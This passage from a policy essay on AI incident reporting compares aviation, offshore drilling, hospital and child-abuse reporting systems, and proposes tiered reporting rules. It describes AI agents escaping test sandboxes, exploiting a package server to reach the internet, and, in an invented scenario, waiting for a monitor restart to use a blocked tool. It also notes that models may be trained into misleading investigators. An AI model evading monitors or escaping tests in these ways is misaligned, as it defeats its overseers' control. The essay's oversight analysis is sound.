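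CBS News' *Near-daily warning signs about helicopters preceded D.C. midair collision, FAA data shows* counts 99 encounters within 500 feet on the same routes in 2024, or 8.3 a month. This is higher than the NTSB's long-run average of 5.6, though the two analyses may have used different methods.

### Why nobody acted

The Army had little of this information. It didn't take part in the programme through which airlines and the FAA shared safety data, and it didn't monitor flight data from its helicopters. Its reporting system contained no reports of accidents, near misses or hazards near the airport, according to Price.

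PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, reviewed its pilots' reports and some collision warnings but did not have the FAA's data on how close aircraft had come to each other. It often reviewed the warnings several months after the event. Helicopter crews whose aircraft had set off a warning in an airliner often never learned of it. One helicopter operator learned of its involvement when investigators looked into this, and it changed its procedures.

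The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data. Its automated system generated 874 reports for the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Homendy explains that staff reviewed them largely for compliance with the rules and classified none as a near midair collision, although pilots and controllers had reported several close calls. Reviewers did not normally look up the voluntary reports that might have explained an encounter. The system's measurements were objective, but staff classified them subjectively, and a review focused on compliance can miss danger because two aircraft can come dangerously close without anyone breaking a rule.

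Controllers at the airport had identified the danger without any of these systems. On 24 May 2013, a helicopter and an airliner nearly collided at the same place in what The Air Current, an aviation publication, calls a nearly identical scenario. A group of controllers proposed moving or removing that part of the route. Members of the group told investigators that more senior managers never explained why they had not adopted it. The controllers also asked the FAA to mark "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused because it used that term for ground hazards.

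On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both helicopters and airliners. Until 2023, the tower's supervisors had to log the time and reason whenever they combined those jobs. The tower then dropped the requirement, which Homendy thinks made supervisors less likely to consider the risks. Writing a report can prompt someone to think about a decision before anyone else reads the report.

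The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* includes the placement of the route and the FAA's failure to review its data and act on recommendations in the probable cause. It lists poor data sharing as a contributing factor. The Board recommends an objective definition of a close encounter, a public database of such encounters, and prompt notice to everyone involved in one.

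This case supports the use of counts more strongly than the others. Officials already knew which accident they feared, radar could measure how close aircraft came to it, and the location of the encounters suggested a remedy. Narratives could have explained why the encounters happened, but the locations and distances were enough to show that something had to change.

### Blowout preventers, part by part

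In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people. The rig's blowout preventer, a stack of valves on top of the well, failed to seal it, and oil flowed into the sea for almost three months.

American regulators tightened their rules on well-control equipment in 2016. Offshore operators must report failures of this equipment, including faults that workers find during tests, to both the government and the manufacturer, which can warn other customers. The reports go to SafeOCS, a confidential programme that began in 2013 with voluntary reports of near misses, according to SafeOCS guidance. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics runs it independently of the offshore regulator.

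The form records which component failed, such as a regulator or a seal, and how it failed. SafeOCS's *User Guide for WCR Equipment Failure Form* sets out increasing levels of investigation, including review by a subject matter expert and, for some failures, a full root cause analysis. A worn seal can therefore be investigated less thoroughly than a fault that forces the crew to stop work and remove the preventer.

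Eighteen operators reported 1,129 component failures for 2017 on 45 of the 59 rigs working in the Gulf, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *BSEE Releases 2017 Blowout Prevention Report* (2018). The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Well Control Equipment Systems Safety* (2023) gives 337 failures for 2023, the fewest since reporting began, although the number of days that blowout preventers were in use was at its highest. The rate was 20.6 failures per 1,000 days of use. For equipment on the seabed, the rate fell from about 43 in 2022 to 23 in 2023.

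The Bureau sees this as better performance, which is plausible, but operators could also have become less willing to report. To check, Bureau staff compare the failure reports with weekly records of well activity that operators send to the regulator. If a record shows that a crew had to pull up the preventer and there is no matching failure report, the Bureau knows that one is missing. This works best for conspicuous failures, because a small leak that a crew repairs between jobs may not appear in the activity records.

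The reports also show where the equipment fails. Since 2017, just over half of the failures in seabed systems have been external leaks, and nearly all of these involved control fluid, which operates the valves. In surface systems, the most common failures were internal leaks. A ring-shaped rubber seal was involved in 52.4% of unplanned removals of surface preventers. Knowing this, a manufacturer or operator could test a tougher seal or replace the existing ones earlier.

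The reports are weaker on root causes. Operators attributed 46.4% of seabed failures and 62.9% of surface failures to "wear and tear". They attributed 14.9% of seabed failures to design problems, 12.4% to maintenance errors and 10.0% to procedural errors. Wear can be a real cause, but the label doesn't show whether a part lasted ten years or two months, or whether an avoidable condition wore it out, so operators can fill in a mandatory field without explaining the failure. The 2017 report, as quoted by Occupational Health & Safety, also found fewer root cause analyses than the expected one per preventer removal.

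Comparisons between seabed and surface equipment also need care. Seabed preventers have far more components and are looked after by dedicated engineers, whereas drilling crews and mechanics usually look after surface equipment alongside their other work. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics notes that reporting practices differ as a result. To improve the comparison, it estimates how many of each component are in use, so analysts can calculate a failure rate for each type of valve.

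Very few of these failures had serious consequences. The average of 795 reports a year comes to nearly 5,600 from 2017 to 2023, and only two of those involved a loss of containment, in which fluid from the well escaped. One of the two, in 2023, released 48 barrels. A scheme that required reports only of spills would have collected two reports in those seven years.

### What carries over to AI

The practice of measuring exposure carries over well from nuclear power to AI. Reactor operators count the hours a reactor is critical and exclude idle hours. AI developers can similarly log runs and tool use, but they should exclude sealed tests when calculating a rate of escapes.

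The benefit of reporting on standard parts applies only partly to AI. Developers share some software and suppliers. The package server that OpenAI's agents exploited in July 2026 was a commercial product, so a precise report could have helped its other users, much as a report on a faulty seal helps other rigs. Models are less comparable than diesel generators of the same type, which have similar failure rates. Two models can behave very differently even if their developers use the same name for the component.

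AI models also change much faster than reactors. The lesson of the 1977 valve still applied 18 months later because the reactors had hardly changed. An AI developer may replace a model within months, before anyone has enough data to estimate how often it fails. Reports on test environments, permissions and monitors may stay useful for longer, since successive models often run with the same ones. Some behaviour also persists across models. For example, agents based on different models set up message boards.

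The greatest difference between these industries and AI is how well accident sequences are understood. A reactor analyst can list the failures that would have to follow a loss of power for the core to be damaged, and can estimate most of their probabilities from experience. Nobody has an equally reliable model of how an agent's escape from a test could lead to a catastrophe. Putting the chance that an AI incident would lead to catastrophe at "4 in a million" would therefore greatly overstate what anyone knows.

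Analysts could still ask which further failures would have made an incident serious. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse might have been serious if the reactor had been running at high power. If an agent reached the internet with working credentials and staff noticed only by chance, an analyst could reasonably rank that above an escape that an automatic control stopped within seconds. Rerunning the incident could then show how likely some of those failures are.

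Multiplying probabilities is riskier for AI than for equipment such as valves, because an agent may look for a way around each barrier. OpenAI's agents, for example, found a new route to the internet the day after testing resumed. If each attempt has a 1 in 100 chance of getting past a control, the chance that at least one of 500 independent attempts succeeds is more than 99%. A capable agent's attempts also aren't independent, since it can learn from each failure and share what it learns.

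*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) offers a way to define AI precursors without a full model of accidents. It draws on rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument with evidence that the model does not pose an unacceptable threat. The developer would then have to notify a government agency within 24 hours of discovering any event that weakened a claim in the case. For instance, if the case claimed that a safeguard blocks help with cyberattacks, the developer would have to report a successful way around the safeguard even if nobody had used it to cause harm.

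This would catch precursors that a threshold based on injury or damage misses. It would also give the report a clear subject, because the developer would have to identify the claim that failed. Ortega limits the proposal to publicly deployed systems, though he notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use. Without that extension, the proposal would not cover most of the test incidents of 2026. It also depends on how thoroughly the developer writes the case. At Davis-Besse in 2002, no indicator measured the thickness of the reactor head, and a developer could just as easily omit a claim about whether agents in separate runs can communicate.

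## What do detailed reports cost, and why are they incomplete?

A developer that logs its incidents can count them in minutes, but its engineers may need days to explain how a component failed. The explanation can also expose trade secrets, security weaknesses and users' conversations, and someone may later use it in court. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of these objections and proposes answers. The paper favours reporting, and at least three of its ten authors worked on it at Google DeepMind. Its answers are proposals, so any evidence for them has to come from other sources.

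### Engineers' time

The engineers who can explain a breach are often the ones who have to stop it. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident response as resource-intensive work that a developer's technical, legal and security teams lead under time pressure. If officials demand a full report while an AI agent is still active on someone else's servers, writing it could delay the response.

Detailed reports also take staff time between emergencies. Suppose a component-level report takes 40 hours of engineering and legal work. A developer with 400 incidents a quarter would need 16,000 hours, or about 33 people working full-time on reports. Reporting only 20 of those incidents in this detail would take 800 hours, less than two people's full-time work. The 40 hours is a guess, and a regulator should measure the real figure in a trial before requiring these reports. Carmakers complained when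 NHTSA proposed more detailed reports without estimating the work involved.

Staged reports answer the objection about emergencies, and some evidence suggests they are practical. American nuclear operators usually have 60 days to report an event. OpenAI published a short notice about the Hugging Face breach the day after discovering its own role, then a technical report in August. Neither example shows how many hours the longer report took to write.

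Software could also fill in some of a report's fields from the logs, such as the model version, tools, permissions and times. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System* recommends this for reports of child abuse, based on interviews rather than a trial. Software could copy a monitor's alert threshold into the form, but a person would still have to explain why somebody chose it. Automation also makes it easy to send reports that nobody has checked, as Amazon did in 2025.

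### Trade secrets and security weaknesses

Competitors could learn about unreleased models from incident logs. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that developers send details of how they build models only to government. Other developers and outside experts would receive information on risks, incidents and safeguards. Their version of an incident report would describe the hazardous behaviour but leave out the model's architecture, training methods, computing power and data.

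That would work for a faulty web proxy, but less well when the fault lies in training. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack to be persistent, and other developers would want to know this before training their own models similarly. A regulator could pass on the general point without the training recipe, if it employed someone who could tell which details mattered.

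Competing developers already share some sensitive findings. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's member companies agreed to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum credits the agreement with concrete improvements at member firms but gives no examples, so outsiders can't judge how much it has achieved. The Forum also warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a duty to report to government. Lawmakers could avoid this by requiring companies to report an incident whether or not they have discussed it with others.

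Attackers would value a government database of every developer's weaknesses. In the invented case of the agent that followed a redirect, other developers could learn of the fault from the sentence "the proxy checks only the first address", but an attacker who read it would also know what to try until every developer had fixed the fault. SB 53 exempts reports from public-records requests, but that doesn't protect them from theft.

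Kolt and colleagues suggest sending cybersecurity reports to cybersecurity agencies and biological ones to biosecurity agencies, so that no single office holds everything. A developer could also keep the full logs and withhold the exact steps of an attack until it has repaired the fault. Both precautions are sensible, but nobody has measured how well they work for AI incidents. Dividing the reports would also make it harder to notice when two incidents share a cause.

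Strict security can also make reports harder to analyse. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the American clearing house for reports of online child abuse. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory, legal limits on NCMEC's use of cloud services have made it harder for the organisation to adopt advanced machine learning. People in the field disagree about whether such sensitive data should be kept in the cloud.

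### Users' conversations

A log of an incident in public use may contain what a customer told a chatbot about an illness or a marriage. Names are easy to remove, but a detailed story can still identify someone. Privacy is a much weaker objection to detailed reports of incidents in tests, where there is usually no customer, although agents that break into other systems may copy outsiders' data into the log.

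NASA has removed identifying details from pilots' reports since 1976. Hiding a frontier AI developer's identity may be harder because there are few such developers and, as Kolt and colleagues note, readers could sometimes infer which one ran a particular evaluation. These researchers propose giving trusted government agencies the company's name and sending everyone else anonymised versions.

Privacy law can also restrict what officials read. In 2021 an American federal appeals court ruled that the government needs a warrant to open a file reported to NCMEC unless the platform had already viewed it. It isn't clear how courts would apply that reasoning to AI logs, but a regulator that asks for whole conversations should expect to face a similar objection. The regulator could avoid most of the problem by asking for the agent's actions and the monitor's scores, and requesting the conversation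 only when the explanation depends on it.

### Reports as evidence in court

A frank account of a failure can help people who are suing the developer over it. The Frontier Model Forum argues that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear penalties or liability. Kolt and colleagues add that a duty to disclose safety tests might deter some developers from testing rigorously, which would be worse than a vague report because nobody would discover the fault.

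California's lawsuit against OpenAI gives company lawyers a reason to be cautious about disclosure. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing too little, so saying less is legally risky too.

Kolt and colleagues propose "safe harbours", modelled on environmental and financial regulation, that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation. A broad safe harbour could leave victims without a remedy. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but let victims obtain the original logs, so a company would gain nothing in court by writing a vaguer report.

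The evidence for such protection is mixed. Pilots, who get some protection from penalties, have sent NASA candid accounts for decades. A 2005 US law gave hospitals legal protection when they send accounts of harm to Patient Safety Organizations. But *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), found that the programme had fallen short in helping hospitals learn on a national scale. Legal protection may still have made individual hospitals more candid.

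### Who will read the reports?

Regulators have sometimes wanted less detail. The FDA accepted spreadsheets to reduce its medical device reviewers' workload, and it later found most expedited reports from cancer drug trials uninformative. The Frontier Model Forum argues that vague definitions lead companies to report different things, so officials receive more reports but can compare fewer of them.

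This is a weak argument against detailed reports on frontier incidents at the volume seen in 2026. California says OpenAI disclosed more than 80 incidents to investigators, which is only about half the number of event reports that American nuclear operators filed in 2024, and the NRC screened all of the nuclear reports. The argument becomes much stronger if a law covers every blocked action by every customer's agent, which could mean millions of events.

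Besides handling the volume of reports, a regulator needs staff who can understand what the engineers wrote. Kolt and colleagues expect governments to need significant time and talent to build this capacity. NCMEC has struggled to keep technical staff because technology companies pay more, and a frontier AI regulator would be competing for people who earn even higher salaries.

### Harm that hospitals never recorded

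The same inspector general has twice measured how much harm hospitals' own systems miss. Each time, investigators identified harm in a sample of patients covered by Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, then asked the hospitals whether they had recorded it. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers patients discharged in October 2008, and HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) covers patients discharged ten years later.

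| | Discharged October 2008 | Discharged October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Systems checked | Incident reporting | Incident reporting and other surveillance |
| Harm events captured | About 14% | About 35%, with another 16% unclear |
| Staff did not see the event as reportable, or as harm | 61% of all events | 46% of missed events |
| Staff normally report such events, or should have captured this one | 25% of all events | 8% of missed events |

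The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the later study also counted events that hospitals found through other kinds of surveillance. That study is based on hospitals' answers about 266 harm events, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025).

Hospitals told investigators that they had trouble distinguishing 20% of the harm events they missed from the patient's underlying disease, and another 4% came to light after discharge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. An AI developer has similar trouble when an agent's password theft looks like an ordinary login.

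A larger share fell outside the hospitals' definitions of a reportable event. Staff had often noticed the event but regarded it as a known complication or side effect. Several hospitals required reports only for serious injury or death. A developer's engineers could likewise dismiss an agent's attempts to get round a filter as normal behaviour in a hacking test, and nobody would then compare those attempts across tests.

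Hospital staff did not always report serious errors either. The earlier study's sample included "never events", grave errors that hospitals are supposed to prevent entirely, such as surgery on the wrong part of the body. Staff had voluntarily reported none of these events, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012).

These studies don't measure how often fear stopped staff from reporting. Some of the staff who usually report such events but didn't this time may have worried about blame, and others may have been busy. Hospitals are also unlikely to tell a federal inspector that their staff hid something. Still, the figures suggest that legal protection would solve only part of the problem, since many people stayed silent because they didn't think the event counted as reportable. A clearer definition of what to report would help more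 with those cases.

Far fewer events reached the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined 94 events that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five. They voluntarily reported seven of the other 79. Because only 15 events in the sample had to be reported, the true share of required events that hospitals report could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Even at 62%, a regulator that relied on these reports would miss more than a third of the events it required hospitals to report.

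Hospitals formally investigated only 17 of the events, and 11 led to safety improvements, according to Periop Leader (2025). Detail about causes was therefore missing even for many events that staff had recorded. Hospital administrators in the earlier study knew that the totals were incomplete, but they kept using the systems mainly because "they value staff accounts of events", according to a finding quoted in Health Data Management's *Many Patient Harm Events Unreported*. A good account of one event is useful even if nine similar events are missing, but a rate calculated from one event in ten can be badly wrong.

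To measure what share of incidents it catches, an AI developer would need a second, independent search. Anthropic's discovery of a fourth incident while preparing records for METR shows that a first search can miss some. An outside team could search a random sample of logs and check how many of the incidents it found were already in the developer's records.

### How to lower a count or empty a narrative

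A developer can report fewer incidents without changing its models. Suppose it reports 40 loss-of-control incidents in one quarter, and its managers then decide that an agent's escape from a hacking test is "expected test behaviour" and no longer counts. If the next quarter also has 40 incidents and 24 are such escapes, the developer reports 16, which looks to the public like a 60% improvement.

Managers might sincerely believe the new definition is correct, as hospital staff presumably did when they classed harm as a known complication. The developer could also search less thoroughly for incidents, or group several escapes into one incident. Some carmakers' staff simply wrote "strange odor" instead of "fire".

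Officials can detect reclassification if the developer must also report how many events it considered and excluded, and if they read a sample of the excluded ones. They should keep old files as well. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024), an audit of technology companies' published figures on child abuse reports, compares two consecutive quarterly data files from Meta. Of 2,633 figures that should have matched, 113 (4.3%) differed, and 77 of those went back to the last quarter of 2020. The revisions may have been honest corrections, but a reader who had only the later file wouldn't know that Meta had changed the figures.

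Narratives are harder to manipulate by changing a definition, but lawyers can remove their content. In the invented case of the faulty proxy, the component-level record also faults the model and the monitor. After legal review, it might become:

> During testing, certain automated traffic was temporarily inconsistent with intended network settings. The company identified the matter promptly, took appropriate measures and is not aware of any harm.

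Every statement in this version is defensible, and it might satisfy California's request for a "short and plain statement", but another developer could learn nothing from it.

There is little direct evidence of how often lawyers do this. *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem* (Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues, 2024) cites a federal civil servant who recalls that platform employees would suggest improvements to their reports and that their lawyers then seemed to stop them. That is one person's impression, and protecting a client is a lawyer's job. Specific questions leave less room for such editing. If a form has fields for the score the monitor gave and the score at which it alerts staff, the developer has to supply both numbers or openly decline.

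### Millions of tips about child abuse

American law requires online platforms to report any child sexual abuse material they become aware of to NCMEC's CyberTipline, and NCMEC makes the reports available to police. But the law doesn't specify what a report must contain (The Washington Times, 2026). The tipline received 36.2 million reports in 2023. NCMEC considered only 49% of the 2022 reports actionable. The others lacked information or concerned images that many people had already reported.

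Grossman and colleagues interviewed 66 people, including platform employees, NCMEC staff, police officers and lawyers. Officers struggled to decide which reports to investigate first. Two reports might each describe a person uploading one image, and officers couldn't tell from the reports which one would lead to a child the uploader was still abusing and which would lead nowhere.

Platforms have more incentive to file many reports than to make each one complete. Under the REPORT Act of 2024, a platform that fails to report illegal material faces a maximum fine of $600,000 to $1 million, depending on its size and whether it has failed before, so its staff also report images they are unsure about. Executives may be unwilling to assign engineers to make sure the form's fields are complete. One platform at first sent the IP address a user had logged in from, but police needed the one the user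 had uploaded the file from.

Officers can lose time when a platform leaves a single checkbox empty. The form has a box for marking suspected memes, images that people share as jokes or in outrage, but some platforms don't use it. An officer then needs several minutes to close each unmarked report. At five minutes each, 500 of these reports would take about 42 hours.

NCMEC can't easily correct this with written instructions, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that NCMEC is a governmental body or agent. If NCMEC told platforms what to look for, courts might treat the platforms' searches of users' files as warrantless government searches. A regulator probably has more freedom to specify what it needs when it asks an AI developer about the developer's own proxy or monitor.

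In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, 380,000 of them from Amazon. Journalists and lawmakers took this as evidence of a flood of AI-generated abuse images. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. Amazon had been checking data it planned to use for training AI models against digital fingerprints of known abuse images. The reporting form had a single "Generative AI" box, which companies ticked for several different reasons.

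NCMEC told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the files nor their fingerprints and that companies "choose not to give detail". But in The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026), an Amazon spokesperson says that because of how the company sourced the data, "we don’t have the data that comprises an actionable report". Amazon also said it had set a low bar for a match to avoid missing anything.

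In 2025, Amazon filed 1,098,047 reports about training data. Its staff later reviewed the material and confirmed only 4,376 cases. The company retracted the other 99.6% as false positives and sent web addresses for the confirmed cases to NCMEC. So at least some useful information was recoverable, although Amazon may not have had it ready when it filed the reports.

The retraction changes the apparent trend. NCMEC counted 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025, a 22-fold rise. Without Amazon's training-data reports, the 2025 total is about 400,000, six times the 2024 total. Even that figure is hard to interpret. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), 133,000 of the remaining reports had too little information to show how anyone had used AI, and about 7,000 involved users who had generated or possessed AI-generated abuse material.

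NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* names 12 companies, including Amazon's AI division, the dating app Grindr and xAI, that didn't provide enough information in more than half of their reports to work out which police force should receive them. The share of Grindr's reports that gave a location fell from 35% in 2024 to 4% in 2025. In early 2026, NCMEC saw significant improvements from all three companies. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance, but journalists were also asking about Amazon's reports by then, so it's unclear which kind of pressure led to the improvements.

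## How could a reporting duty combine the levels?

Most researchers who have designed a reporting system for AI would combine several kinds of report. They disagree about which kinds should be compulsory, and several do not specify how much a developer should write about each event.

### Where the researchers' designs differ

*An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (CSET, 2024) recommends mandatory reports of certain incidents, voluntary reports of others, and an open channel for the public and journalists. CSET found that voluntary reporting in healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare, so it recommends a standard way to classify incidents. An independent agency would investigate the causes of significant incidents.

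Wei and Heim describe a reporting system in terms of seven choices: its goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how close an event must come to harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterwards. They leave documentation aside, so the level of detail is not one of the seven, but they note that near-miss reports need supporting information to be useful, such as how users and systems interacted.

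Gailmard and colleagues would start by requiring companies to report only severe events, such as security breaches and "emergent malicious behavior". Companies could report lesser events voluntarily. Officials would widen the criteria later, as the FDA did with Sentinel, its system for monitoring the safety of medical products. The design covers models after release, so it would exclude most of the test incidents of 2026.

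*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published by the research organisation GovAI two months after the Hugging Face breach, asks for much more. Its proposals would make near misses reportable and cover training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases, rules on which data developers must preserve, and more reliable ways to attribute an agent's actions. Developers would have to plan repairs, and someone would check that they carried them out. GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of lessons between developers.

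The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) covers the implementation of SB 53. It lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. It also says the state must make sure it gets enough information on serious incidents.

| Design | Compulsory reports | Voluntary reports | How officials learn about causes |
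|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Certain incidents | Other incidents, from companies and the public | An independent agency investigates significant cases |
| Wei and Heim | Severe incidents | Usually near misses | The developer amends its first report |
| Gailmard and colleagues | Severe events after release | Less severe events | Officials analyse detailed reports themselves |
| GovAI | Incidents and near misses, including those in tests | Not among its recommendations | Independent investigators use data the developer had to keep |

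The main dispute is whether reporting near misses should be voluntary or compulsory. Wei and Heim's own evidence suggests that participation in voluntary schemes is unpredictable. NASA's aviation programme has received more than two million reports, but when the American railway regulator copied it, only 23 of 800 railway companies took part. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing, because these companies compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical information. There are so few frontier developers that if even two or three stayed out, the reports would have a large gap, which favours GovAI's compulsory version.

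A law can make reporting compulsory without punishing the near miss itself. For example, it could fine a developer for concealing that a model escaped from a test, but not for the escape. Wei and Heim find a consensus in the literature that people who report their own near misses shouldn't suffer for it. GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours for the same purpose.

Wei and Heim also suggest that learning and enforcement may need separate systems, as in aviation. But if developers reported near misses to one office and severe incidents to another, the offices might not notice when a near miss and a severe incident had the same cause. The offices could share one database, with a legal bar on using near-miss reports as evidence.

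### Small incidents with the same cause

A threshold that applies to one incident at a time can miss a fault that causes many small ones. The EU has dealt with this problem in finance, where its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures and attacks. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in two or more member states, or losses above €100,000.

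Under a further rule, in Delegated Regulation 2024/1772, a firm must treat incidents that fall short of these thresholds as one major incident if they happened at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause, and together meet the criteria for a major incident. Firms have to check for such groups every month. If a faulty update causes three outages in four months and each costs a bank €40,000, no single outage reaches the loss threshold, but their combined cost of €120,000 does. The shared cause only has to be apparent, so the bank doesn't have to prove it before adding the outages together.

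NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, has a similar rule for cloud services, data centres and some other digital companies, set out in Implementing Regulation 2024/2690. The rule uses the same six-month period and the same test of an apparent root cause. The incidents must together have caused, or be capable of causing, a direct financial loss of more than €500,000 or 5% of the company's annual turnover, whichever is lower.

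AI laws have no equivalent. Gomez and colleagues find no provision in SB 53 for adding incidents together, and nothing in the EU's AI Act that implements pattern detection. The EU's code of practice lets a provider group similar incidents in one report, but only if they were already reportable.

Their own framework would group incidents with the same technical, capability or contextual cause. They tried it on ten real or alleged cases, including the sexualised images that users of xAI's Grok created without the subjects' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A single image might score two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the whole series scored four or five. This shows that grouping can change a decision. The test is weaker evidence that the framework would work for other people, because the researchers who designed it also chose the cases and judged the results.

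The financial rules would need one change to catch new failure modes in AI. They add up harm, so they would miss 12 harmless escapes from a test. An AI rule could instead require a report whenever, say, three events in six months have the same apparent cause, whether or not anyone was hurt.

### Three kinds of event, one set of records

A combined duty could require more or less detail depending on what officials still need to learn. The deadlines in the version below come from existing rules in New York (72 hours), California (15 days) and nuclear power (60 days).

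| Kind of event | First report | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Severe: serious harm, or an agent inside an outside organisation's systems | Short notice within 72 hours of discovery | Component-level report within 60 days, then updates until the repair works |
| New: a safeguard failed, or an agent exceeded its limits, in a way that no listed failure mode describes | Incident-level report within 15 days | Component-level report within 60 days and a short entry for each repeat |
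| Routine: a listed failure mode without serious harm | Quarterly count by component, with denominators | A description and the logs of any event the regulator selects |

A developer would keep an entry for every event, including routine ones, with the dates of occurrence and discovery, the model version, one or more codes and a one-sentence description in plain words. The description is quick to write and makes it easier to revise the taxonomy, because developers can search old descriptions and recode earlier events when officials add a code. Without the descriptions, a new category would contain no earlier events, and a failure that had been happening for years would look as if it had just begun.

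Gailmard and colleagues recommend regular reviews of reporting criteria, or expiry dates that force lawmakers to reconsider them. California has amended its data breach law several times, for example to cover biometric data. A list of AI failure modes would probably need revising every few months, so an agency should maintain it rather than a legislature.

For routine events, officials need to know what is normal. Gomez and colleagues propose adopting a practice from banks, which track fraud losses against a baseline and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. They warn that a baseline requires a lot of data, and that without common definitions each developer will in effect set its own baseline. The regulator should therefore define the categories and the unit of counting first. Once every developer counts the same way, officials can also compare companies and ask why one has, say, five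 times the usual rate of a particular failure.

Developers would have to keep the logs long enough for someone to request them. A one-year retention period would have been enough for Anthropic's fourth incident, which came to light about eight months after it happened. But even a complete log can be misleading. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, warn that reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful behaviour, can give models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that there is not yet a reliable way to minimise this.

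The follow-up report would explain the causes, or state that they are unknown, and show how the developer tested its fix. A plan for a fix is not enough to close a case, because OpenAI's agents got out again the day after the company resumed testing on a rebuilt server.

Independent investigators would examine the worst cases. They should also examine a few others chosen at random, including near misses, so that developers can't predict which explanations an outsider will check. Wei and Heim think the NTSB's lack of regulatory power makes companies more willing to cooperate with its investigations, which is a reason to keep the investigators out of the agency that issues fines.

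### 412 events in one quarter

Suppose a developer records 412 events from April to June, of which six are severe, 12 are of a new kind and 394 are routine. In the 12 new events, agents waited until the monitor restarted after an update, then used a tool it would otherwise have blocked. The first happened on 6 April, and staff found it the same day. The 12 events occurred about once a week and did no harm.

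| When | What reaches the regulator |
|---|---|
| Within 72 hours of discovering each severe event | Six short notices |
| By 21 April | An incident-level report on the first agent that waited for a restart |
| As staff find the repeats | 11 short entries |
| By 5 June | A component-level report on the new failure mode |
| Within 60 days of discovering each severe event | Six component-level reports |
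| By 30 July | Counts for all 412 events, by component and kind, with denominators |

The report of 21 April is the most valuable early document because it lets officials ask other developers whether their agents keep running while monitors restart, even if it doesn't explain why the agents waited. A second developer might then search its logs and find three similar cases that it might otherwise have dismissed as brief gaps in monitoring.

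By 5 June the developer may know more. Its component-level report could explain that agents had access to the update schedule, that the tool accepted requests while the monitor was off, and that the model had no instructions about restarts. The repair would be to pause every agent during a restart. The developer could then stage 1,000 restarts and report how often an agent still got a request through.

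The company reports the 394 routine events to the regulator as counts: 140 for the test environment, 96 for tool permissions, 72 for the model, 58 for the monitor and 28 for everything else. If the 140 test environment events came from 700,000 test runs, the rate was 2 per 10,000 runs, which officials can compare with earlier quarters and other companies. The table should also include the other 18 events, so that the total comes to 412 and nobody can move an event out of one group without adding it to another.

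At 40 hours each, the quarter's seven component-level reports would take 280 hours of staff time.

### If nobody recognises the 12 as new

The monitor was offline, so the developer's staff might understandably misfile the 12 events under "monitor offline", a failure mode already on the list. No report would then arrive in April, and the first trace of the problem would be in the 30 July table, 100 days after the incident-level report was due. The 12 extra events might stand out under that one code, but they probably wouldn't if staff had spread them over several codes.

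A recurring-incident rule might help sooner. Four events would have occurred by the end of April, and a monthly check for shared causes would have a good chance of finding the word "restart" in all four descriptions. Whoever does the check would have to read the descriptions, because software that compares codes would miss the link if the codes differed.

The regulator could also ask for descriptions of a random sample of the events labelled routine. The developer would have given 406 events that label, 12 of them wrongly. A sample of 40 would have a 72% chance of including at least one of the 12, and about a one in three chance of including two or more. A sample of 80 would raise the chance of at least one to 93%. A single description might be enough if it mentioned that the agent had waited.

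Reports from other companies would provide another chance to identify the behaviour. If a second developer recognised it as new, the regulator could describe it to all developers and ask them to search their records. The first developer would then find its 12 events, provided it still had the logs. The first developer should be able to correct its earlier reports without a penalty.

None of these checks helps if the developer never recorded the events. In this case the monitor was off by definition, so the only evidence would be in the tool's own log.

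### Who decides what is new?

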